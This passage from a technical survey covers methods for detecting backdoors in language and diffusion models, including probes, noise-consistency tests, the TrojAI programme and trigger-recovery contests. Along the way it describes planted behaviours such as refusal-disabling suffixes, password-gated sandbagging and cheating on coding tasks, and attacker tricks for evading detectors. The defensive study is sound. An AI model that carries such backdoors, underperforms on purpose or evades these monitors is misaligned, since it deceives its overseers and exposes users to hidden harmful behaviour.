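|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Reese and colleagues) | many labelled clean and compromised models | not large language models | a probability |
| Spectral test of adapters (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 500 labelled adapters per model family | 3 billion parameters | a yes or no |
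| Trigger reading (Khilar) | the base model and six clean fine-tuned versions | under 0.5 billion | one candidate token |
| Behaviour reading (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | the base model | 4 billion | ranked lists of words |

Most shared fine-tuned language models start from a few public base models, so the base is often available, although the supplier may not say which one it is. Like any reference model, it has to be clean. A GAN trained from scratch has no base model to subtract, and using weight statistics would require training a collection of clean and compromised generators.

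Inspectors also have to plant the backdoors in the labelled examples themselves, so the detector learns to recognise their particular method. An attacker who anticipates the test can often arrange the weights so that the statistic it measures looks normal.

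## Watching activations and noise predictions while the model runs

Even when the weights look normal, a backdoor has to change the model's computation when the trigger appears, and an inspector may see that change by watching the model run. In a language model, the inspector can watch the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. In a diffusion model, the inspector can also watch the model's prediction of the remaining noise at each step.

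Activations show only what the model computes for the current input, even though the weights always contain the whole backdoor. Without the trigger, the units that serve the backdoor may stay inactive, like the silent units that Rawat and colleagues looked for in GANs. Most dynamic tests therefore detect a harmful mode only while it is active. To find it beforehand, the inspector needs an input similar enough to the trigger to produce some of the same activations.

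### Neighbouring noise predictions in diffusion models

A diffusion model's noise predictions normally change little from one step to the next, because the picture changes little in between. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, a trigger in the prompt disrupts this pattern, and the prediction changes abruptly at the steps where the target begins to replace the picture that the prompt describes. For a prompt $c$ and step $t$, the measure is

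$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}(\hat{\epsilon}_t(c), \hat{\epsilon}_{t-1}(c)),$$

the mean squared difference between the noise predictions at two neighbouring steps. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, though a high value means that the predictions are inconsistent. Steps count down from 50, where the picture is pure noise, to 0.

Early predictions vary much more between harmless prompts than later ones do, so the detector needs a separate threshold for each step. It runs 500 harmless prompts to obtain the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the measure at each step, and then sets

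$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t \sigma_t, \qquad k_t = 2.5 + 3.5 \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}.$$

The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean at the step with the most variation and 6 standard deviations above it at the step with the least. The detector flags a prompt if the measure exceeds the threshold at any step from 50 down to 20, the first 60% of the process.

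A fixed threshold of 3 standard deviations would cause more false alarms as the number of steps increased. If the steps were independent and the measure normally distributed, it would flag about 4% of harmless prompts over 31 steps and 33% over 301.

The team tested five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used text-to-image model. Half of the test prompts contained the trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The three other detectors work as follows:

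- T2IShield examines the attention between the words of the prompt and the parts of the picture.
- UFID generates several pictures from slightly altered inputs and checks whether they are unusually alike.
- NaviT2I masks words in the prompt and measures how much the activations change in the first step.

The table gives accuracy in percent, using the better of two versions of T2IShield.

| Trigger | Target | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC |
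|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an invisible character | adds a patch to the picture | 51 | 51 | 91 | 94 |
| "I like this photo." | adds a patch to the picture | 51 | 59 | 75 | 91 |
| "beautiful dog" | a zebra instead of a dog | 49 | 54 | 63 | 74 |
| a nonsense word | a fixed picture of a hacker | 72 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| a made-up name for a toy | a toy instead of a dog | 59 | 67 | 53 | 75 |
| Average | | 57 | 65 | 75 | 86 |

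The hacker-picture backdoor replaces the whole image and is the easiest to notice. The toy backdoor disturbs the predictions mainly in the middle and later steps, which explains why NaviT2I does little better than guessing on it.

The low score for the zebra may be due more to the backdoor than to the detector. In the team's repair experiments, this trigger worked on only 47% of prompts. A detector that flagged exactly those prompts and no harmless ones would have an accuracy of about 73%, close to the 74% in the table. The toy backdoor worked on 93% of prompts, so this explanation does not apply to it.

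The paper reports accuracies but not false-alarm rates. With equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, an accuracy of 94% means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 12%. If the two rates are equal, the detector flags 6% of harmless prompts. In a service where one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, that would mean about 600 false alarms for every triggered prompt. An operator would need a much stricter threshold, and the paper does not report how many triggers the detector would then miss.

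The detector requires neither the weights nor any triggered examples, so an outside auditor could use it if the company agrees to share the model's noise predictions. It adds almost no computing time, because the model makes these predictions anyway. For one of the backdoors, accuracy stayed above 90% as the number of steps varied from 20 to 500. On the larger model SDXL, accuracy averaged 79% across four backdoors.

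The baseline depends on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Changing the scale alters the size of the noise predictions, and detection became much worse when the baseline was measured at a different scale from the one in use. An operator who lets users choose the guidance scale needs a baseline for each value.

The team also tried to evade the detector. Training a backdoor to keep neighbouring predictions similar made it harder to detect but visibly damaged the pictures, with and without the trigger. Confining the backdoor to the last 40% of the process, which the detector ignores, did not work at all, because by then the picture's content is already fixed and the model is only refining details.

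Catching one prompt that contains a trigger can be enough to repair the model, even if nobody knows which words are the trigger. The team had a language model write 100 longer versions of the caught prompt, generated a clean picture for each with a reference model, and retrained the suspect model on the affected steps. This took about three minutes on one data-centre graphics processor and reduced the average attack success rate of four backdoors from 85% to 1.5%. The reference model can have backdoors of its own, as long as it behaves normally on these prompts.

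### Linear probes in language models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations. In the simplest version, an inspector collects pairs of texts that differ in one respect, runs the model on them and records the activation vector $h(x)$ at some layer. The probe is the difference between the two averages,

$$w = \text{average of } h(x) \text{ over one kind of text} - \text{average of } h(x) \text{ over the other kind}.$$

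What the paired texts share largely cancels out, leaving a direction associated with their difference. A new prompt's score, $w \cdot h(x)$, is high if its activations lie far in that direction. Computing the score takes one multiplication per component of $h(x)$, so an operator can check every prompt before the model starts to answer.

In 2024 Anthropic described "defection probes" for sleeper agents it had trained. It built the probes from general contrasting pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. These probes separated prompts on which the model would misbehave from others with an AUC above 0.99, and they performed well for several base models and triggers.

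Even with an AUC of 0.99, a threshold that catches 90% of triggered prompts also flags about 2% of harmless ones, assuming the scores for both kinds of prompt follow normal distributions with the same spread. The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy cases, because researchers had trained them to switch between two sharply different kinds of behaviour. A model that accidentally learned to misbehave might not represent the switch as clearly.

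More recent work shows that a probe can miss a trigger if it measures the wrong contrast. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of a model with a trigger that makes it continue English text in French. The first layers combine the words of the trigger, the middle layers carry the signal in directions that ordinary language probes do not pick up, and the last layer turns it into French words. An operator using such probes to watch the middle layers for French would see nothing unusual until the model was about to write it.

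A probe requires white-box access and a guess about which contrast matters, but no triggered examples or reference model. The weight-difference monitor described in the previous section avoids the guess but needs the base model.

### Harmful requests that come to resemble harmless ones

Some operators might prefer to monitor for harmful requests, whatever the cause of a harmful answer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could fail in the later layers when a backdoor switches off refusals. The study compared activations in a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

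In the first layer, harmful requests looked much the same with and without the trigger, and both differed clearly from harmless ones. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless ones. In layer 31, they were more similar to harmless requests than to untriggered harmful requests of the same kind. This would explain why the model stops refusing, because the later layers no longer receive the signal that normally leads to a refusal.

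The result suggests that a monitor could flag requests that look harmful in the early layers and harmless in the late ones. Li and colleagues did not test such a monitor, and it might also flag jailbreaks. That would be useful to an operator but would not show that anybody had planted a backdoor.

Li and colleagues instead used the observation to search for triggers. Their gradient search starts from three exclamation marks and changes one token at a time until the model's output for harmful requests resembles its output for harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. On the Llama-2 model, they succeeded on 80% of harmful requests on average, compared with 82% for the planted triggers.

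This similarity is unsurprising because the researchers kept only strings whose success rate reached 90% of the original trigger's. A real inspector would not know that rate, and the researchers themselves describe the defender as not knowing the trigger. They also report no search on clean models. The strings may well be ordinary jailbreaks, like those that gradient search found in ToxScreen's models, and nobody has checked them with a test such as ToxScreen's curvature filter.

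The search was more useful for disabling the backdoors. Li and colleagues compared each unit's average activity on harmful requests containing the found strings with its average on normal requests. They selected units whose activity rose by more than a set amount and proportion, and some whose activity changed sign. They then greatly reduced the corresponding weights, which affected about 0.1% of the units.

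Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to below 3%, both for the planted triggers and for the strings found by the search. Ordinary pruning left the rate at 30%, and additional safety training left it at 23%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. For a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

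The paper lists a damping factor of 0.01 for its experiments, but elsewhere gives 0.1 as the default and reports that very low values severely damage ordinary performance. This discrepancy needs to be clarified before anyone relies on these figures. The method also disables backdoors without identifying them. If reducing these weights only makes a model more inclined to refuse, it would lower a jailbreak's success rate in a clean model too. A test on clean models would show whether the selected units are specifically related to the backdoor.

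### Features that respond to a trigger without controlling it

A sparse autoencoder offers a more detailed view of the activations. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \geq 0.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is a direction, and $h_j$ is how strongly that direction is present. Most of the $h_j$ are zero for any one token. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as text in a particular language.

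Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two models from the Gaperon family, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The developers of these English–French models had planted two harmless backdoors in them. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German.

The researchers wanted to know which features respond to the triggers and which of those features cause the change of language. To answer the first question, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with random training text without the triggers. They scored each feature by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's activity that occurs on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active). A feature with a recall of 95% and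 a precision of 19% has an F1 of only 32%.

To answer the second question, they set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and added a feature's direction on ordinary prompts to see whether the model changed language.

In layer 15 of the larger model, they found features with a perfect or nearly perfect F1 wherever they looked. But only features from the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its results, had much effect on the language:

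| Trigger | Where the features come from | Best F1 | Triggered texts in the target language, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | output of the attention heads | 1.00 | no reduction |
| French | residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% |
| German | residual stream | 0.999 | 92% → 0% |

Adding a feature from the French residual-stream run made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, compared with 1% for the attention feature with a perfect F1. An operator could use either feature to detect the trigger, but removing the attention feature would leave the backdoor intact.

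A high F1 may not even show that a model has a backdoor. In these runs, triggered examples made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training text. The trigger words were frequent and unusual enough that the autoencoder might have learned a feature for them even if they had no effect on the model. The study does not include a control model in which the words have no effect, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues used such a control when they read triggers from weights.

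German was much harder to induce than to suppress. Across the layers of both models, adding a feature never produced German in more than 1% of texts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German in training. But in a separate experiment with an autoencoder whose training text contained no triggers, one feature produced German in 93% of texts. The model can evidently be steered into German, so the features that respond to the trigger may be the wrong ones to add.

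That separate experiment was meant to resemble an audit by someone who does not know the trigger. At layer 15, the best features had an F1 of 82% for French and 91% for German. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick these features out of tens of thousands, which an auditor without the trigger could not do. These autoencoders also reproduced the model's activations too poorly for a removal test at that layer. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's version, without removing any features, reduced triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero.

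The method is better at explaining a known backdoor than at finding an unknown one, because it needs triggered examples to select the features. It also takes a lot of computing time to train an autoencoder for every layer of interest, in this case on about 4 billion tokens. The team also tried a Gaperon model with 24 billion parameters, but training did not converge reliably.

### Comparing the suspect with a model trained to match it

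An inspector can look for a harmful mode beforehand by searching for ordinary prompts that produce unusual activations in the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues compare these activations with those of a public model, which they first train to match the suspect model's activations. They call this training activation-matched fine-tuning. Without it, the comparison would not work well, because any fine-tuning changes activations on nearly all prompts.

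The training uses only ordinary prompts from a public collection of chats. Let $h_\ell^s(x)$ be the suspect's activations in layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^r(x)$ those of the reference model. Training adjusts the reference model to minimise the average over all prompts of

$$\sum_\ell \frac{\|h_\ell^r(x) - h_\ell^s(x)\|^2}{\|h_\ell^s(x)\|^2}.$$

Dividing by the size of the suspect model's activations stops the deepest layers, where activations are largest, from dominating the result. The reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary prompts but not the hidden behaviour, because the training prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger.

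The inspector then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt by the remaining difference at its last token:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos(h_\ell^r(x), h_\ell^s(x))\right).$$

This is zero if the activations point in the same direction in every layer. Neither model has to write an answer.

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Another language model wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, and the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The next table compares the score of prompts that contain the actual trigger with the score of a revealing group from this set, both in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The two columns are only roughly comparable because the paper describes the baseline for these scores in two different ways.

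| Hidden behaviour | With the trigger | Revealing group | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | Harry Potter, without the obsession | 6.2 |
| slants policy answers for federal employees | 7.0 | education policy | 3.1 |
| makes romantic advances to users in distress | 7.7 | recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| obeys harmful requests placed between lines of Shakespeare | 205 | jailbreaks in archaic language | 6.4 |
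| obeys harmful requests followed by a memorised string | 65 | requests for help with cyberattacks | 5.8 |
| fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26 | multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| cheats on coding tasks | 22 | prompts that reveal automated grading | 8.9 |

All the triggers produce high scores, so the method could serve as a monitor, although the operator would have to run a second model on every prompt. The last column is more useful for finding a mode beforehand. An inspector who saw Harry Potter near the top of the list could try variations on it and perhaps find the trigger. For the policy backdoor, the claim to be a civil rights lawyer also scored 3.0, so each half of the trigger provided a separate clue.

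These two clues are weak on their own. If the scores of harmless groups follow a normal distribution, about 0.7 of 518 groups would score above 3 by chance, and a score of 6 would be practically impossible. But every list has groups at the top, even a clean model's, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not measure how often an inspector would wrongly infer a backdoor from a clean model's list.

The researchers' choice of groups also made some of the successes easier. They included prompts about Harry Potter and about obsession with a fictional franchise, and a general collection might contain few or none of either. For the model that cheats on coding tasks, they warn that nearly all of its additional training involved automated grading, so the high score may reflect that training as a whole rather than the cheating in particular.

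The method did worst on political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. Sensitive topics ranked first for Qwen2.5, with a score of 3.6. For the DeepSeek model, no relevant group ranked in the top ten, and even prompts on the censored topics scored only 0.9. Haselhorst and colleagues note that a difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version cannot show whether anybody intended the behaviour.

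Triggers that are arbitrary strings pose a more basic problem, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. For the model that obeys harmful requests after such a string, the top of the list showed only that it handled harmful requests differently from the reference model, and the string remained unknown. Some such difference would be expected anyway, because the two models had received separate safety training.

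Someone planting a backdoor can also try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. In the strongest version of this attack on the Harry Potter backdoor, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without losing the backdoor. A milder version weakens that conclusion. It moved the group to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An inspector might not read that far down the list, and an attacker who can repeat a request may be content with a trigger that works about half the time. Most of ToxScreen's negative-tone backdoors kept working under a similar constraint, but nobody has run activation matching on those models.

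The inspector needs white-box access and a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect model. When a Llama model was the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the ten highest-ranked groups contained little or nothing relevant. Each suspect also requires its own fine-tuning run on several thousand to 30,000 prompts. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has tried the method on much larger models or on models that reason at length before answering.

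## Sealed tests, blind audits and scans of public models

Most published detection scores come from researchers who tested their own method on backdoors they planted themselves. These scores can be too high even when the researchers are honest, because they usually try many settings, such as different thresholds or numbers of search steps, and report the best result.

Suppose a detector is no better than a coin toss, and its designers test it on 100 models, half of them compromised. Any one setting will label about 50 models correctly, give or take 5. If the designers try 50 settings whose errors are independent, the best will get about 61 right. With only 12 test models, the best of 50 such settings would get about 80% right.

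Detector designers also choose the backdoors they test on, and they naturally choose ones that fit their idea of how backdoors work. Elijah and TERD, two detectors for diffusion models, performed almost perfectly in their designers' own tests but much worse when the next team chose the triggers.

Hiding the test models from the designers largely solves the first problem but only partly solves the second, because somebody still has to plant the backdoors, and detectors may learn that person's habits.

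### How TrojAI sealed its models

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started its TrojAI programme in 2020. Contracted research teams wrote detectors, which were tested on models hidden from them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories trained the models and ran the tests. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them compromised.

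The programme ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. A detection round normally had three sets of models:

- a public training set, with labels, on which teams developed their detectors,
- a test set that stayed on NIST's servers and determined the official results, and
- a holdout set, also hidden, with which the evaluators checked for overfitting.

Teams submitted their detectors as software containers. Each ran in a virtual machine with no network connection and no help from the team. For the official results, a container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new population of similar models. The programme kept the test models sealed, although sharing them would have been simpler, because it wanted automatic detection and people could have studied shared models by hand.

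Scores on sealed models still leak a little information. A team could submit its detector about every 12 hours and use the scores to slowly tune it to models the team had never seen. The evaluators checked for this in the image-classification round of February 2021. Detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but no better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had overfitted to the public models, but apparently had not learned much from their scores.

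The public models also came from the same process as the hidden ones, with the same kinds of architecture and trigger. To make the task more realistic, the evaluators released fewer and fewer public models. Some later rounds provided just one clean model and one compromised model.

### What the scores reward

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. The detector outputs a probability $q$ that a model is compromised, and the penalty is $-\ln q$ if the model is compromised and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is clean. For a clean model, the penalty is therefore 2.3 when $q = 0.9$ and 4.6 when $q = 0.99$, although both values lead to the same wrong decision.

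Teams responded by adjusting the confidence of their detectors' outputs. One submission could output only two values, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of its round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team separated clean from compromised models better than any other in the round, with an AUC of 0.992, but its cross-entropy was 0.244.

The programme then made AUC its main measure. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so users cannot work out from it where to set the threshold. Two detectors in a later round ranked every model correctly but had cross-entropies of 0.28 and 0.32, which means they typically assigned a probability of only about 75% to the right answer.

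### Trigger inversion against weight analysis

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They describe weight analysis as fast but much less effective on large, complex models. The next table gives AUCs for selected rounds. The inversion column gives the best team's result, and the last column gives the result of fitting a logistic regression to individual weights. The two columns come from separate analyses, so small differences between them mean little.

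| Round | Models in the test set | Trigger inversion | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Three text tasks together, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
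| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Three rounds have figures for both approaches. Inversion did better in one, the classifier trained on weights did better in another, and they tied in the third. The case for inversion rests mainly on the February 2023 round, which mixed datasets and architectures. In that round the weight classifier did little better than guessing, while inversion still performed well. The object-detection round before it had used two architectures and a single dataset, which suits a weight classifier.

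Results varied about as much between teams using the same approach as between approaches. In February 2021, three teams using inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

Inversion takes far more computing time because it runs a new search on every model. For object detectors, several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours per model on average, but the limit was 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts shortened the search with a method called ODSCAN. It starts by trying to change the labels of all the boxes the model can draw. Every few steps, it drops the boxes that hardly respond and continues with the rest. A scan takes a few hundred seconds.

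The same group made gradient search work on text classifiers. Their method, DBS, replaces each unknown trigger token with a weighted average of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$v = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Here $v_i$ represents token $i$, and the search adjusts the scores $z_i$. At a high temperature $T$, the average blends many tokens and the search moves smoothly. At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one token, as a real trigger requires, but the search easily gets stuck. DBS therefore lowers the temperature in stages. On 1,584 text models from three rounds and 120 models with stealthier backdoors, it detected more backdoors than four earlier methods did.

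Attackers can prepare for such a search. Another team in the programme built an attack called GRASP, which evaded gradient-based inversion by controlling how quickly the model's output changes around the trigger. This did not weaken the backdoor.

### The language-model rounds

Most of TrojAI's models were classifiers, object detectors or game-playing agents. The programme included no image or audio generators, and only 194 of its 19,264 models, about 1%, were large language models. Its conclusion about inversion is therefore based largely on models with a fixed list of possible answers.

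The language-model round of April 2024 used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as targets, which turned out to be too easy. If the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a compromised model given "mercury" would complete the phrase, because those words had appeared together so often in fine-tuning. Four teams reached an AUC of 1.00.

Reese and colleagues describe two of the successful methods, neither of which reconstructs the trigger with gradients. One, BAIT, recovers the hidden reply by guessing its first token. Averages over a small set of test prompts are noisy, so BAIT follows several candidate words at each step and drops continuations the model is too uncertain about.

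The other method, from the research institute SRI, looks for memorised text. It splits a sequence that the model has generated into a beginning $x$ and a continuation $y$, and computes

$$P(x,y)\,\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

The score is high if the model is likely to produce the sequence and the continuation would be unlikely without that beginning. A planted trigger and its reply fit this description. Like Microsoft's scanner, the method relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples.

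BAIT's designers also compared it with five gradient-based methods, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on 125 language models. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the gradient methods. The comparison was not independent, but it agrees with the result of Hughes and colleagues, whose gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger from a language model. These failures are consistent with TrojAI's praise of inversion, because gradient inversion worked on classifiers, and the inversion method that did well on language models recovers the reply and needs no gradients.

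The perfect scores also come from just 12 hidden models. If half were clean, guessing would rank all 12 correctly only once in 924 attempts, so the detectors were clearly detecting something. But even with no false alarms on six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. BAIT scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, without further tuning.

To enter the round, a compromised model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. In a follow-up test, the evaluators ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models that had failed this requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker triggers had lowered the median AUC by only a small amount, less than 0.05.

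Detecting a backdoor can depend more on how it was trained than on how strong it is. The evaluators fitted linear probes to the activations of 40 models from the same family, using triggers they knew. Some of the harmless prompts ended in the trigger's last word without the rest of the trigger, so that a probe could not just recognise that word. The best layer gave an average AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the hidden reply directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it had placed the reply at a random later point. The learning rate and the share of poisoned data had almost no effect.

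For a later round in October 2024, the evaluators replaced the fixed replies with a change in behaviour. After the trigger phrase, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product. The advertisements suit the question, and many do not appear in the training data. BAIT looks for one recurring sentence, which such a model does not have. The programme's table of inversion results does not include this round. Despite the perfect scores of April 2024, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

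### Detectors that did not travel

Three of the early rounds, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, had nearly the same task of classifying images such as traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The evaluators tested each round's detectors on the models from all three. One team's December detectors did well on the December and August models, but none did well on the February models. By February, that team had detectors that also worked on the older models, but another leading team's still did not.

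One team's results show how overfitting develops. Its first submission, in February 2021, performed poorly. The next three did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and it was the first to meet the programme's target. Without the hidden models, the team might well have thought one of the three overfitted versions was its best.

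The gap was wider between tasks. Reese and colleagues say that a detector for images often fails on language, and that teams had to work hard to adapt even a sound general idea. Within a task, many detectors worked on new architectures and source datasets but were sensitive to training details, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the model's final accuracy. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't be sure of these details.

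Combining detectors helped, and combining detectors from several teams helped more than combining those from a single team. But the improvement was less reliable on the holdout models than on the test models.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

Even a detector that transfers well can find real errors in a model that nobody has tampered with. TrojAI's evaluators expected this and tried to reduce it by training models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that a strange error would more likely point to a backdoor. False alarms still persisted throughout the programme.

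The ODSCAN paper reports that an optimised patch can change the result more than half the time in object detectors that nobody has tampered with. It also reports that when a model responds only to a very specific trigger, the patch ODSCAN reconstructs often works just 50–70% of the time. Success rate alone cannot separate a reconstructed trigger from an ordinary weakness in that range, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in the changed boxes.

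The Purdue group's Ex-Ray deals with the same problem in image classifiers. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the model take pictures of Alex for pictures of Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the smallest set of internal units whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two men, also swap the model's answers.
2. It finds the corresponding set for pictures of Alex with and without the patch.
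3. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch has merely given Alex something like Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural.

Adding this check improved the accuracy of three scanners by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner and the test. The check needs two categories to compare, which a generator usually does not have. The nearest equivalent for language models is a test that separates jailbreaks from planted triggers.

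The evaluators also searched directly for natural trojans by testing whether a clean model's errors depend on circumstances that should not matter. One classifier of places had a "military facility" category. Its performance on that category was very different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than for all others (z-score −14.3). This was the most extreme result from 288 time windows, which lasted 1 to 12 hours and started at every hour of the day, but even with that many tries, chance would almost never produce a value that large.

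Someone who knew of this weakness could exploit it by choosing when to be photographed. It would matter little to the user whether anyone had planned it. Reese and colleagues propose to measure whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with stronger weaknesses of this kind, but leave this to future work. The experiments in their chapter on natural trojans in language models compare a clean model with models that contain planted triggers, so they do not show how common accidental triggers are.

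A human reviewer can sometimes settle a doubtful case by recognising the reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, entrants reconstructed triggers from an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. The second-placed entry, from TrojAI's evaluators, refined the reconstructed pictures with a diffusion model. From its pictures, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish and 88% a sandwich, but only 5% recognised elephant skin and 3% an apple. Guessing would have given 12.5%, so those last two pictures misled people.

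### Competitions to find a trigger

In TrojAI, a detector could score well without identifying a trigger, but public competitions have required entrants to find the trigger itself. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 was an early example for language models, and BAIT later reused the challenge's target sentences in its tests.

*Competition Report* (Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known successor. The organisers released five versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. Each had a different secret suffix that switched off its refusals, planted in the same way as the "SUDO" backdoor. Entrants had the models themselves. They knew that every model was compromised, what the backdoor did, and that the suffix was 5 to 15 tokens long. The organisers appended each proposed suffix to a private set of questions and used a reward model to measure how harmful the answers were.

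Twelve teams submitted valid entries. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{67}$ possible suffixes of up to 15 tokens. One entrant still found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and, for another model, missed only the final exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes the winning entry, which used random search. The winners changed a candidate suffix at random and kept the changes that improved it. They drew only from a restricted set of tokens and discarded candidates that did not match the organisers' hints about spaces and spelling. Their entry had the best score on three of the five models and overall. Other teams adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient to the task.

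The result shows that people can recover a trigger from a language model when they know enough about its form, but it is weaker evidence about what an inspector could do with an unfamiliar model. The contest included no clean models, so it did not test for false alarms. Hughes and colleagues also list it among work that assumes a trusted clean model of the same family, which their own inspector did not have. The score measured harmfulness, so a suffix unrelated to the trigger could also have scored well. However, the organisers concluded that planted triggers elicit behaviour close to the worst that any suffix can, which gave entrants a reason to look for the real triggers.

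### Blind audits

In a blind audit, human investigators do the searching, which TrojAI's rules did not allow. An organiser trains a model to have a concealed objective or behaviour, and investigators who took no part in the training try to work out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

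An audit is closer to what an inspector needs than a test of an automatic detector, because the auditor has to describe the hidden behaviour. A wrong description is easy to recognise, whereas a detector that only returns "compromised" or "clean" can be right half the time by guessing if half the models are compromised. Auditors can also follow up a clue that no designer foresaw, such as an odd preference in otherwise harmless answers.

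Each audit takes skilled people a long time, so organisers can use only a few models, and a result on one or two models does not give a detection rate. If the auditors know that the model conceals something, the exercise also cannot measure false alarms. Organisers could fix this by including clean models without saying which they are. The auditors' access matters just as much. The task is far easier for auditors who can search the training data than for those who can only send prompts, and people who download a model are rarely given its data.

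### Scanning public collections

Most of the models in a public collection are presumably clean, whereas about half of TrojAI's were compromised. This changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 shared models are compromised and that a detector catches 95% of compromised models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The expected numbers are

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \ \text{true alarms}, \qquad 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 200 \ \text{false alarms}.$$

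Of about 209 alarms, 9.5 (4.5%) are true. If half the tested models were compromised, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

The number of alarms would not reveal the attack either. A collection with no compromised models would produce 200 alarms on average, give or take 14, so 209 would look normal. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, including both clean and compromised ones.

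Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no sign of a coordinated attack. This makes a large, crude campaign less likely. But given the numbers above, the scans could easily miss ten carefully made models among thousands, especially since detectors did worse on unfamiliar kinds of model.

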